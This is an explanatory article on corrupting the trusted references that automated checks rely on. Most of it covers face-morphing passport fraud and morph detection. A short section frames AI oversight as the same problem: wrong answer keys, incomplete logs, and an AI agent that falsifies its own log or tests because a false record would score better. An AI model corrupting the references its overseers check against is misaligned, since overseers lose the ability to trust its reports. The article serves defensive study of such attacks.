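# Attacks on the trusted references that automated AI oversight relies on

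## What an automated check takes on trust

An automated check compares something new with something already on file. A border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photo, and an automated grader compares an AI system's answer with an answer key. The item on file is the *reference*, and the check treats it as correct. If the reference is wrong, the comparison can work properly and still produce the wrong result. An attacker can therefore cause a wrong result by either fooling the comparison or corrupting the reference.

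Passport authorities know the second route from the *morph*, a face image blended from two or more people so that each of them can match it. AI developers have reason to consider it too, because they use software (often other AI models) to mark AI systems' work, read their logs, check their credentials and test their code against a specification. Each of these checks needs a reference that some person or system supplied.

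### The check as a function

Write a check as V(x, r), where x is the new evidence and r is the stored reference. Most checks come down to a score and a cut-off:

V(x, r) = accept if s(x, r) ≥ t, and reject otherwise.

Here s measures how similar x and r are, and t is a threshold the operator chooses. For an exact-match grader, s is 1 when x and r match and 0 otherwise.

"Accept" means only that x agrees with r closely enough. The operator wants to know whether this traveller is the person to whom the state issued this passport, or whether this answer is correct. To conclude that from an "accept", the operator must also assume that r stands for the right person, event or requirement. The link between r and what it stands for is called the *binding*. If r* is the reference that ought to be on file, the operator wants V(x, r*) but gets V(x, r), and the two are guaranteed to agree only when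 r = r*. A better camera or algorithm improves s but has no effect on r.

Biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, distinguishes a "match" from a "mated" pair. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard vocabulary for the field, defines a match as a decision that the new sample and the reference come from the same source. A mated pair actually does come from the same source, which has to be established with non-biometric evidence. A system that only compares samples can therefore declare a match, but it can't establish that the pair is mated.

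### A passport, from application to gate

A passport's reference is created at *enrolment*, long before anyone uses it. A person applies and hands over a photograph, and the state, as the *issuer*, accepts the photograph, stores it on the passport's chip and vouches for it. Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues objected in *Face Morphing Attacks*, a paper for a 2019 conference on border biometrics, that in most European states the applicant supplied this photograph, on paper or as a file, when an official could have taken it on the spot.

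The *checkpoint* comes later, at the border, where the traveller puts the passport on a reader and the gate checks both the chip and the face. ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets passport standards, requires chips to carry a digital signature, which the gate verifies to confirm that the issuing state saved the data and that nobody has tampered with it. (Protection against cloned chips is optional, and states differ in what they add.) To check the face, the gate compares the reference image from the passport with several consecutive frames from a live camera (Busch, 2023, *Morphing Attack Detection*), and it opens if the score clears the threshold.

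Suppose the photograph on the chip is a morph, m, of two people, a and b. If the morph is good enough, V(a, m) = accept and V(b, m) = accept, so both people can travel on one passport. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, written at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call such a document "fraudulently obtained genuine". The booklet, the chip and the signature are all real, but the document is no longer tied to one person. *The Morphing Attack*, from the EINSTEIN project, a European research consortium on border security, gives ICAO's term for that tie, the "unique link". Ngan and Grother report that the prevalence of these passports is unknown and that the cases so far came to light through ordinary border and immigration work.

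### A grader with an answer key

An automated grader has the same parts. Suppose a test for AI agents asks how many days there are from 1 February to 1 March 2024. At enrolment, the test writer forgets that 2024 was a leap year and files 28 as the *reference answer*, when the correct figure is 29. At the checkpoint, months later, an agent does the task and the grader compares its output with the reference answer. The grader fails an agent that replies 29 and passes one that replies 28. It has no bug, and rerunning it would give the same verdict.

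Some graders are themselves language models, and one of those might detect the leap year. The check would improve because the grader used a second source, its own arithmetic, not because it compared x with r more closely.

The comparison between passport fraud and attacks on AI oversight is an analogy, and published work supports part of it. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), starts from passports, driving licences and university degrees and designs a digital equivalent that machines can verify. In *AgentDID* (2026), an issuer vouches in a similar way for the identity of an AI agent. Logs, specifications and answer keys are like passports only in that each serves as the reference r in some check V(x, r). Cases of morphed passports show how a sound check can fail, but not how often anyone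 has corrupted the references in AI oversight.

### Four properties of a reference

"Can this reference be trusted?" runs together several questions with different answers. Four properties are worth keeping apart.

*Authentic origin* means that the reference comes from the issuer it appears to come from. In 2008 the security researcher Jeroen van Beek altered passport chip data and signed it with his own key, for a country that does not exist. The signature matched the data, so an inspection system could detect the forgery only by checking whose key it was, and not every system checked.

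*Integrity* means that the record has not changed since its issuer made it. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a digital credential in which a university states that Pat is one of its alumni. If someone replaces "Pat" with another name, the credential is no longer the one the university issued.

*Completeness* means that the record contains everything it should. If an AI agent runs ten commands and its log lists only nine, a reviewer who reads the log will get a wrong idea of what the agent did, even if all nine entries are accurate and nobody has altered the file.

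*Truth* means that the content is correct. Suppose Pat never attended the university but received a credential because a clerk ticked the wrong row. The university did issue the credential, nobody has altered it, and no field is missing, but it is false. The leap-year answer of 28 is another example.

### What hashes and signatures secure

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires a good hash function to make it infeasible to find either an input that yields a digest specified in advance or two different inputs that yield the same digest. In practice, changing a single pixel of a photograph changes its digest. Someone who notes the digest on Monday and keeps it somewhere safe can tell on Friday whether the file has changed. A digest doesn't show who made the file, since anyone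 can compute one. It also stops being useful if whoever alters the file can replace the noted digest too.

A *digital signature* also identifies the signer, who has two linked keys, a private key that must stay secret and a public key that anyone may have. In most NIST-approved schemes, the signer hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest. The verifier hashes the file again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the new digest. If it does, someone with the private key signed exactly this file. An e-passport chip, for example, holds a hash of each of its data files, including the photograph, and the state's signature over those hashes. A changed photograph no longer matches its hash, and replacing the hash as well makes the signature invalid.

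Even a digital signature depends on a trusted reference, because a system can verify it only with a public key that it already accepts as the signer's. NIST gives the example of a person who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. The signature will verify. The remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted authority binds the public key to its owner after seeing proof of identity. This is another enrolment, and without it, NIST observes, someone can forge a signature just by falsely claiming an identity.

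If the certificate is sound and the private key has stayed private, a signature establishes the data's origin and integrity. It cannot establish that the data is true, because the signing algorithm works the same way whether or not the data describes the world correctly. No step of the verification involves the person in the photograph or the calendar for 2024. In the W3C's standard, Sporny and colleagues write that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". They define verification as checking whether the credential follows the specification, whether its cryptographic proof holds and, where the credential has a status to check, whether the issuer has since withdrawn it. They leave each verifier to decide by its own rules whether to believe the content, and they put the methods for deciding outside the scope of the standard. Bernstein and colleagues report that the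 W3C had adopted the data model as a full web standard by May 2025.

An automated check also can't easily confirm that a log is complete. A signature can be valid even if the log it covers has only nine of the ten entries it should have. Hash chains, which tie each log entry to the one before it, can expose a later deletion, but they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

ICAO describes a chip's data as "genuine" when the chip passes inspection. The word can mislead, because a morph on a properly issued passport is also genuine in this sense.

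### False from the start, or altered later

A reference can be false at enrolment, or someone can alter it afterwards. Help Net Security's *Detecting face morphing* describes both cases for passports. In the first, an accomplice applies under their own name with a morphed photo, and the state issues a real passport. In the second, a counterfeiter puts a morphed photo over the original in an existing passport. The page may then show signs of tampering, and the printed photo differs from the signed copy on the chip, which is why ICAO tells inspectors to compare the chip's data with the physical document. The accomplice's passport has neither trace, and there was never a true version of the reference to compare it with. From the day of issue, the signature also protects the false photo from correction, just as it would protect a true one.

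If the person who alters a record also controls the signing key, they can give the altered record a valid signature, and it will look to a verifier like an ordinary new enrolment. The change may then show only in the reference's *provenance*, the documented history of where it came from and who handled it.

References can also go out of date without tampering. Faces age, and ISO/IEC note that error rates generally rise with the age of the reference. A specification that was correct when filed can be wrong a year later because the requirement has changed.

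Why a reference is false is a separate question from when it became false. ISO/IEC define a fraudulent enrolment record as one that somebody created or modified to support wrongful or criminal activity, and expressly exclude records that are wrong by accident. Some cases fall in between. Busch and colleagues mention applicants who retouch their photographs to look younger or more beautiful, which is deliberate manipulation but not an attempt to share a passport.

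A false reference answer affects a single verdict in the same way whether its author made a mistake or lied, but across many verdicts the motive makes a large difference. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has ten false reference answers. If the ten are honest mistakes, they will mostly lower every competent system's score by the same small amount, and the ranking will barely change. If an attacker chose them to match mistakes that one particular system makes, that system gains a percentage point, and rivals that answered correctly lose one. The answer key's error rate is 1% in both cases, so an audit that reports only the rate would miss the difference.

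### Who might corrupt a reference

An *outsider* has no authority over the reference and has to get false material accepted or break in. The passport applicant with a morph submits the photograph, and the issuer adds it to the state's database. In AI oversight, a stranger who contributes false items to a public test set would be in the same position. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed security design for AI agents that work across organisations, opens its list of 14 attack scenarios with an outsider who has no account.

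An *insider* can change the reference as part of their job. Examples include passport clerks, engineers who maintain an answer key, and anyone who holds a signing key. Signatures help least against insiders, because an insider's false record can be properly signed. NIST acknowledges that when a trusted party generates a key pair for someone else, that party knows the private key, and the owner has to trust it not to sign in the owner's name.

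The remaining candidate is the AI agent being checked, which may have produced part of the reference, such as the log of its own actions or the tests for its own code. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026), a paper on linking agents to the people they act for, counts both malicious humans and rogue AI agents within the system as adversaries. *AgentDID* treats an agent's report of its current state as unreliable until someone verifies it, since an adversary may have taken control of the agent and made it misreport. An agent could also produce a false record without an adversary's involvement, either by mistake or because the false record would score better.

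These categories overlap in practice. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an agent that follows an adversary's instructions while its token stays correctly signed, its model hash matches and every cryptographic check passes. The adversary is an outsider acting through the agent's own access. A defender may never learn who gave the instructions, but can look up and restrict which people and systems have permission to write to the reference.

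## How a morphed photograph gets into a genuine passport

### From a warning to a demonstration

In *Morph Passports and Border Control*, Busch (2020) traces passports' reliance on the face to a March 2003 ICAO resolution that endorsed the facial image as the primary biometric for travel documents. Every e-passport chip must hold a facial image, while fingerprints and iris images are optional, so a checkpoint may have no other biometric to use when the photograph is morphed.

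Matthew Lewis and Philip Statham described the risk of morphing at the Biometrics Consortium Conference in 2004. Five years later, ISO/IEC classed it as a vulnerability in FDIS 19792, the final draft of a standard on evaluating the security of biometric systems. Busch and colleagues quote the draft's warning that an attacker might plant "amalgamations of biometric features from 2 or more individuals", such as morphed faces, in a reference database.

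*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) was the first paper to show that the attack was feasible. It opens with a story about a criminal who sees an advertisement for cheap flights, remembers that he would be arrested if he used his passport, and asks a good friend to obtain one that will work for both of them. The research was part of FIDELITY, a European project on e-passports whose aims included stopping one person from getting two passports. The three researchers had found the opposite problem, that two people could share one passport. Researchers began looking for countermeasures only after this, and Busch dates the message "Brussels - we have a problem!" to December 2015.

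### Accomplice, application, issue and gate

The fraud needs an accomplice who is entitled to a passport and has no criminal record, and a second traveller who wants to use that passport. Ferrara and Franco (2022) describe the steps in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*. The accomplice applies with the morphed photograph, and an officer compares it with the accomplice, sees a good likeness and accepts it. The state issues a passport that Ferrara and Franco call "perfectly regular", and the second traveller takes it to an automated gate.

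The morph therefore has to get past both an officer and a recognition algorithm. The accomplice's face should dominate so that the officer sees only the accomplice, but the second traveller's face must be strong enough for the gate to match it too. Ferrara and Franco show an even blend, in which an expert might notice differences from the accomplice, and a blend weighted towards the accomplice, which is almost indistinguishable from the accomplice's own face. Both kept enough of the second traveller's features to fool commercial recognition systems. Uwe Seidel of the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, told a workshop in 2025 that a 30% share of another person's features can be enough for a match, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*.

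Morphs are hard for an officer to spot. Ngan and Grother show one morph of two well-known people and another of two unknown people. Viewers recognise both faces in the celebrity morph, but the other looks like a photograph of a stranger. An officer has usually never met the second traveller, and people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces even without a morph. The photograph is also small, typically 3.5 by 4.5 centimetres, and where applicants submit it on paper, printing and scanning hide many of the fine traces that blending leaves. Ngan and Grother add that a morph of a man and a woman will usually look wrong to an alert official, while one of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is considerably harder to spot.

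A border guard may do no better than the gate, since the guard also sees a traveller who resembles the photograph. Busch and colleagues expected morphed European passports to keep turning up at borders for at least ten years after a complete switch to supervised photo capture, because passports issued before the switch would stay valid for that long.

### Two ways of blending faces

Morphing came from computer graphics and psychological research, and the older, landmark-based technique still works much as it did there. Software finds corresponding points in two portraits, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the mouth. It shifts both faces towards a shared shape and then mixes their colours, with a weight that sets how much each person contributes. Flaws tend to appear where points are missing or inaccurate. Hair and ears can show a ghostly double outline, and an iris may have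 two reflections. Careful retouching can remove these traces, though Ferrara and Franco describe it as skilled manual work.

Generative morphs come from neural networks trained to produce faces. The network converts each portrait into a list of numbers, mixes the two lists and generates a new face from the mix, so there are no misaligned outlines to blend. The earliest such method, MorGAN, produced images of 64 by 64 pixels, too small for a passport photograph, which needs at least 90 pixels between the eyes. Later systems reached 1,024 by 1,024. For a long time, though, generative morphs tended to lose the likeness of one or both contributors and were easier for recognition systems to reject than landmark-based morphs.

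Fraudsters used to have to choose between a clean morph and one that matched both contributors, but a newer method has largely removed that trade-off. The generator in *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) starts from the numerical description a recognition system makes of each face. On one set of real portraits, 98.7% of its morphs matched both contributors on all three commercial systems tested, against 70% to 96% for seven landmark-based methods. On a set of synthetic portraits, the figure was 63.6%, in the middle of the range for the older methods.

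### Why the gate accepts both people

A modern face recognition system turns each photograph into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. *Arc2Morph* uses the recognition model ArcFace, which produces 512 numbers per photograph and scales every arrow to length one. Training moves arrows for the same person close together and arrows for different people apart. To compare two photographs, the system can use the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It accepts the pair if this score exceeds the threshold t.

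Let u and v be the unit vectors of the accomplice and the second traveller, and let c = u·v be their cosine. Suppose the morph's vector lies exactly halfway between them, rescaled to length one:

m = (u + v) / |u + v|

The squared length of u + v is 1 + 1 + 2c, or 2(1 + c), and its dot product with u is 1 + c. The same holds for v, so the morph has the same score with both people:

m·u = m·v = (1 + c) / √(2(1 + c)) = √((1 + c)/2)

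Two strangers whose similarity score is c = 0.1 each score 0.74 against their morph. The angle between the strangers is 84 degrees, and the morph is 42 degrees from each. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would reject either of them with the other's ordinary passport but admit both with the morphed one.

An algorithm that separates strangers more sharply would not fix this. Lowering c from 0.1 to 0, which puts the two strangers at a right angle, reduces the morph's score with each of them only from 0.74 to 0.71. To bring the score below 0.5, they would have to be more than 120 degrees apart, and a whole population can't be spaced that widely. The squared length of a sum of N unit vectors can't be negative, so N + N(N − 1)c̄ ≥ 0, where c̄ is the average cosine over all pairs. Hence c̄ ≥ −1/(N − 1), which for a million people is practically zero. No algorithm can therefore put a typical pair of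 strangers much more than a right angle apart.

Raising the threshold above 0.71 would stop that morph, but the gate would also turn away honest travellers who scored too low against their own photographs after years of ageing and under airport lighting. An algorithm that scored images of the same person as more similar would help, because the operator could then set a stricter threshold without turning away more honest travellers.

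The same arithmetic applies to uneven blends. If the second traveller contributes 30% and c is again 0.1, the morph scores 0.93 with the accomplice and 0.47 with the second traveller. A score of 0.47 may open the gate, depending on the threshold, and is far above the 0.1 that two strangers would score.

This account is idealised. Fraudsters blend photographs, not vectors, and a network doesn't necessarily place a blended photograph at the midpoint. The live image also differs from the portrait used in the morph, which usually lowers the score. Vendors use their own scoring scales, so 0.74 can't be compared with a commercial system's threshold. Some experimental evidence still supports the account. Di Domenico and colleagues mixed the two identity vectors directly and generated a face from the mixture. On a summary scale where 1 would mean that the morphs fooled every system on every attempt,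 the resulting images scored 0.98 for the real portraits and 0.85 for the synthetic ones.

### Counting successful morphs

In an ordinary impostor test one person tries to pass as another, and the tester counts how often it works. That count is not enough for morphs, because everyone who contributed a face wants to use the passport. Researchers therefore use the *mated morph presentation match rate* (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match all their contributors. With two contributors, whose live images are P₁ and P₂, a morph M counts only if

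s(M, P₁) > t and s(M, P₂) > t.

If 95 of 100 morphs match the accomplice, 60 match the second traveller and 58 match both, the MMPMR is 58%.

Real gates take several images of each traveller, and different manufacturers use different algorithms. MMPMR counts a morph as successful if at least one image of each contributor matches it, and a stricter variant requires all of them to match. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Franco and colleagues, 2022) proposes a table, the MAP, that covers the cases in between. The entry in row r and column k is the share of morphs that each contributor matches on at least r attempts with at least k recognition systems. Morphs counted further down the table match more dependably, and those counted further right work against more systems.

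They tried it on 5,748 morphs made from photographs of 150 people, with ten gate images per person and four publicly available recognition models. Part of their table reads:

| Successful attempts per person, at least | 1 system | 2 systems | 3 systems | 4 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 of 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

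These figures look reassuring and shouldn't. Three of the four models failed to match between 27% and 32% of genuine pairs at the chosen threshold, when European border guidelines allow less than 5%. A system that often fails to recognise the rightful holder will also reject many morphs, but no airport could run it. (The first column is slightly generous in the other direction. The formula counts systems separately for each person, so a morph can qualify by matching the accomplice on one model and the second traveller on another.)

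Comparing the types of morph is more informative, because both were tested against the same faulty models. Of the even blends, 53.5% reached the top-left entry of the table, compared with 25.8% of those in which one person contributed only 30%. A fraudster who made the photograph look more like the applicant would therefore roughly halve its chance of reaching that entry.

MAP is now part of ISO/IEC 20059:2025, an international standard for evaluating how well biometric recognition systems resist morphing. Di Domenico and colleagues describe MAP as the method the standard recommends.

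### Better recognition, little more resistance

The main public test, NIST's *FATE MORPH*, plots each algorithm's MMPMR against its miss rate, the share of ordinary photographs that it fails to match to the right person. Both rates use the threshold at which the algorithm accepts one in 10,000 comparisons between different people. A good algorithm would be low on both.

Few face recognition algorithms come close to rejecting morphs while still accepting ordinary photographs. In November 2022 Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka presented results in *FRVT MORPH* that included a generic algorithm with a miss rate of only 1.2% but an MMPMR of 39%, meaning that nearly four morphs in ten matched both contributors at a setting that let in one stranger in 10,000. An algorithm designed to resist morphs cut the MMPMR to 4.8% but missed 11.2% of ordinary photographs, so about one honest traveller in nine would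 have failed. Another algorithm in the same presentation had an MMPMR of 11% and a miss rate of 2.4%, a much better trade-off than either, though still a poor one for a border.

In 2026 Ngan showed results for five leading developers, Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Their miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had improved little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. The midpoint calculation would predict this if most of the progress went into separating strangers and tolerating poor photographs. In Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization, datasets*, Busch attributes the vulnerability to tolerance. An accurate system has to accept a person despite changes in pose, lighting and age, and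 a morph can fall within the same allowance.

NIST hopes that if developers concentrate on telling twins apart, the morphing problem "may naturally go away". This makes sense geometrically, since an algorithm that could separate twins would have to hold each person's images very close together, and the operator could then set a threshold that excludes the midpoint. But slides that NIST presented in 2025 show algorithms from Idemia and Paravision still falsely matching a pair of twins, and Ngan with her sister. The scores were so high that fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would normally reach them.

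### Known cases and unknown numbers

As far as the public record shows, artists used morphed ID photographs before criminals did. In 2010, four years before *The Magic Passport*, twelve members of the Czech group Ztohoven merged their ID photographs and began living as one another. A spokesman said that the state took eight years to cancel a marriage that took place during the project, according to Vice's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women*.

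In the better-known case, an activist from the art collective Peng! applied for a passport at a government office in Berlin in 2018. Her photograph was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. The officials raised no objection and she received a genuine passport. The collective, which had funding from Germany's federal cultural foundation, was protesting against biometric surveillance. The interior ministry answered that this was a one-off and not a "systematic manipulation of photos", so it did not undermine the country's passports.

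In September 2021 Slovenian police reported that officers at Ljubljana airport had found more than 40 morphing cases in the previous twelve months, according to *iMARS* (2022), a presentation by Ferrara, Franco and colleagues on the European research project of that name. The customers were Albanian citizens, and sellers offered the passport together with an itinerary to Canada via Vienna and Warsaw. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* explains that the passport belonged to a Slovenian and that its photograph combined that person's face with the buyer's.

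*Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (Biometric Update, 2022) reports further details that Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry gave at a conference that year. The travellers had paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros and hoped to claim refugee status in Canada. The cases seem to have started in 2020 with several passengers on one flight, who had already passed through automated gates when an alert Polish border guard caught one of them.

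Nobody knows how many genuine passports contain morphed photographs. Busch's lecture slides of January 2020 put the reported cases at more than 1,000, and the *iMARS* slides of September 2022 repeat that number, so it is a rough minimum rather than a current count. Surveys disagree. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports that the iMARS project asked 20 agencies in 19 countries, and about half had never found a morph while the rest had found between one and five. In another survey, at a conference that NIST organised, ten of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 incidents in 2024, and six more said they had seen at least 50. Respondents may have counted the same incidents, or counted attempts that never led to a passport, and people who attend a face recognition conference are not a random sample of border officials.

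Better record-keeping would solve only part of this problem, because agencies can count only the morphs they catch. A rise in detections could therefore mean more attacks, better checks, or both. Frontex's *International Conference on Biometrics for Borders* (2020) records Olivier Onidi, a senior European Commission official, saying that detections of false identities had risen by 25% in 2019. He attributed the rise to both better checks and new methods of falsification, including morphing. When asked in October 2025 how frequent morphing attacks are, Busch said the question was "impossible to answer".

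## Finding morphs and keeping them out

Software can check the photographs applicants submit for morphs, and agencies can keep most morphs out by taking the photographs themselves. A country that does this still needs detection, because its older passports remain valid and its border gates must read passports from countries with looser rules.

### Missed morphs and false alarms

A morph detector gives each photograph a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. NIST reports a detector's errors as two rates. The *morphing attack classification error rate* (MACER) is the share of morphs that the detector fails to flag. The *bona fide sample classification error rate* (BSCER) is the share of genuine photographs that it flags.

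MACER = morphs not flagged / all morphs

BSCER = honest photographs flagged / all honest photographs

A detector that flags 72 of 100 morphs and 10 of 1,000 honest photographs has a MACER of 28% and a BSCER of 1%. Raising the threshold lowers the BSCER and raises the MACER, so neither figure means much without the other. A program that flagged every photograph, for example, would have a MACER of zero but a BSCER of 100%. NIST therefore fixes the BSCER at 0.3% in its results table and compares algorithms by the morphs they miss at that setting. Research papers often give the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the MACER and BSCER are equal.

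### Looking for traces in a single photograph

*Single-image morphing attack detection* (S-MAD) needs only the suspect photograph, so an agency can use it even on a first application. The software measures features that blending tends to disturb, such as skin texture, the edges around the iris and nostrils, and the fine noise across the image. A classifier, usually trained on labelled morphs and genuine photographs, turns the measurements into a score.

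S-MAD works well on morphs from a tool that supplied its training examples, but Ngan and Grother describe its accuracy on morphs from an unfamiliar tool as "often very poor". Early results showed the same pattern. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that S-MAD algorithms generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a BSCER of 1%. The exception was an algorithm from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs in one set made with software that used the university's own morphing techniques.

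The Bologna algorithm also missed many more of the same morphs once they had been printed and scanned, while most of its competitors flagged nearly every scanned photograph, whether morphed or genuine. These detectors would have been little help to an agency that takes applications by post.

Newer methods do better, though their results still depend heavily on the photographs. Ramachandra (2026) combined a large pretrained image model with measurements of fine detail in *R-FLoRA*, and tested the detector on two collections of faces that it had not seen in training. Its equal error rates were 7.1% and 15.3%, the lowest of the ten methods compared. When the threshold was set to miss only 1% of morphs, the detector wrongly flagged 18% of genuine photographs in one collection and 43% in the other. The training set contained morphs from all seven tools in the study, so the test covered new people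 and cameras but not new morphing tools, which could well produce higher error rates.

One response is to train only on unmorphed photographs, so that the detector can't overfit to particular morphing tools. *SRL-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) uses the fact that fine detail in natural images is weaker than coarse detail by a fairly regular amount. It subtracts the expected pattern and flags photographs in which the remainder looks unusual. Its equal error rate averaged 4.8% over nine test sets but varied widely. On morphs made with FaceMorpher, the rate was 0.1% for one collection of portraits and 16.5% for another. An agency would have to test such a detector on its own applicants' photographs before relying on a published figure.

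### Comparing the photograph with a trusted one

*Differential morphing attack detection* (D-MAD) uses both the suspect photograph and a photograph of the same applicant or traveller that the agency knows is not a morph. At a border, the gate's camera takes the second photograph. At a passport office, it could be an earlier photograph that an official took.

In a common design, the program subtracts one photograph's face recognition vector from the other's. A classifier decides whether the difference looks like ordinary variation between two pictures of one person or like the influence of a second face. Another design, called demorphing, tries to remove the known person's contribution from the suspect photograph and checks whether another face remains.

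D-MAD looks mainly for a second identity, which every useful morph must contain, whatever software made it. As a result, Ngan and Grother found its accuracy more consistent across morphing methods, including methods that NIST keeps secret from developers. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that, by Ngan's figures, one of the leading algorithms caught roughly 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred unmorphed photographs. Ngan considered the best systems very close to being useful in practice and suggested running them in the background first, with officials investigating flagged cases afterwards.

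Ageing, injury, plastic surgery and poor image quality can all make an honest pair look suspicious. D-MAD also needs a second photograph that is itself sound. If a passport office compares a renewal photograph with the one from the previous application, and the applicant submitted a morph of the same two people both times, the photographs will agree. (The same limit would apply to a second reference for checking an AI system.)

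### Blending the photograph again

A method from August 2026 uses morphing to detect morphing. Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, take the document photograph D and a trusted live photograph L, and blend them half and half into a new image R. A recognition model then gives two similarity scores, one for D and L and one for L and R, and the detector uses the change between them:

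Δs = s(L, R) − s(D, L)

If D is a genuine photograph, D, L and R all show the same person, so the score should barely change. If D is a morph, blending in the live photograph increases the live person's share of the face, so the score should rise.

The midpoint arithmetic that explains why gates accept morphs also gives a rough estimate of the rise. An even morph of two strangers scored 0.74 against either of them. Blending it again with one of them raises the score to √((1 + 0.74)/2), or 0.93, so Δs is 0.19. An honest pair that starts at 0.90 rises only to 0.97, a change of 0.07.

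If every blend fell exactly at the midpoint, Δs would equal √((1 + s)/2) − s, where s is the original similarity of D and L. Δs would then depend only on s, so the extra blending would add no information. Any benefit must come from the ways real blended images depart from the midpoint.

Re-morphing improved detection in the experiments, but not with every blending tool. On the harder of two main test collections, plain similarity had an equal error rate of 11% when the live photograph could show either contributor. Re-morphing with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, reduced this to 7.2%, and an older landmark-based tool reduced it to 8.6%. A third generator raised it to 17%, probably because it didn't preserve the faces well enough. On the easier collection, the landmark-based tool gave error rates near 0.1%, but there were only 102 honest pairs. Even a detector that raised no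 false alarms on them could have an actual false-alarm rate of almost 3%.

The detector's accuracy depends more on who is in the live photograph than on the blending tool. Jin and colleagues used the diffusion model for blending and set the threshold to catch 99% of morphs in the harder collection. When the live image showed the second traveller, the detector flagged 0.25% to 5% of honest pairs, depending on the recognition model. When it showed the accomplice, the detector flagged 76% to 86% of them. Some morphs were only 30% second traveller, so they looked very much like the accomplice and there was little difference to detect.

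This is a problem for passport offices, where the accomplice applies and the earlier photographs on file are of the accomplice. The comparison is easier at the gate, but by then the state has already issued the passport. All these results come from digital images, and Jin and colleagues leave printed and scanned images to future work.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a passport agency handles one million renewals, each with a trusted earlier photograph, and 100 of the new photographs are morphs. Nobody knows the real number, so 100 is an assumption. Suppose also that the detector performs as Ngan described, catching 72% of morphs with a BSCER of 1%.

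It flags 72 morphs and misses 28. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest applicants, or 9,999 people. The share of alarms that are real is

72 / (72 + 9,999) = 0.7%,

or about one in 140. More generally, if p is the proportion of photographs that are morphs,

share of alarms that are real = p(1 − MACER) / [p(1 − MACER) + (1 − p)BSCER].

With 1,000 morphs per million the share would be 6.7%, and with ten it would be 0.07%. The detector is still informative, because an alarm in the original example raises the probability of a morph from one in 10,000 to one in 140. That is enough to justify checking again, but not to accuse anyone.

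The agency could raise the threshold or require a second test. The table shows what would happen to the 100 morphs under each option. The rates for the higher threshold are illustrative, and the last two rows assume that the second test has the same error rates as the first and that the two tests' errors are independent.

| Rule | Morphs flagged | Honest applicants flagged | Alarms that are real |
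|---|---|---|---|
| One test: 72% caught, BSCER 1% | 72 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| Higher threshold: 50% caught, BSCER 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Flag only if both tests agree | 52 | 100 | 34% |
| Flag if either test objects | 92 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Requiring both tests to agree cuts false alarms by 99%, but lets 48 morphs through instead of 28. The improvement also depends on the tests making independent errors, which is unlikely when both use the same pair of photographs. An applicant whose face has changed after an illness may well trigger both. If the second test flagged 20% of the honest applicants flagged by the first, instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and only 2.5% of alarms would be real. A second test helps more when it uses different evidence, such as a fingerprint or a fresh photograph.

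Whether 10,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on how each one is handled. If a first look took ten minutes, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. Sending 10,000 people to an office for a new photograph would be a much larger imposition.

Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the threshold according to risk and staffing. A passport office that expects few morphs might choose a threshold that raises no more alarms each day than its reviewers can handle. An airport gate already turns away some honest travellers, and a morph detector would turn away more. To compensate, the operator might loosen the face comparison slightly, which would admit more impostors, or skip morph detection for passports from countries that take photographs under supervision. Where applicants enrol from home, a lower threshold makes sense if those it flags can easily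 go to a staffed office.

### What to do after an alarm

NIST's 2025 guidance, by the same two researchers, gives one procedure for when S-MAD flags an application and another for when D-MAD flags a traveller.

For an application, the investigator first looks for visible flaws and, if the photograph arrived as a file, reads its metadata. The metadata may include a date that contradicts the applicant's account or the name of a morphing program, though a careful fraudster would edit it. For a renewal, the investigator retrieves all earlier photographs filed under the claimed identity and compares the new one with each, using D-MAD, ordinary face recognition and inspection by eye.

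The investigator can also search the new photograph against the whole database. For a genuine renewal photograph, the search should return the applicant's own earlier pictures with very high scores. For a morph, it tends to return pictures of one or both contributors with high but noticeably lower scores. The search can also help with first applications, because an honest newcomer should match nobody closely, while a morph may match a contributor who already has a passport. Many agencies already run such searches to find duplicate applications, so they could start without buying a dedicated morph detector, although they would have to work out which scores are suspicious.

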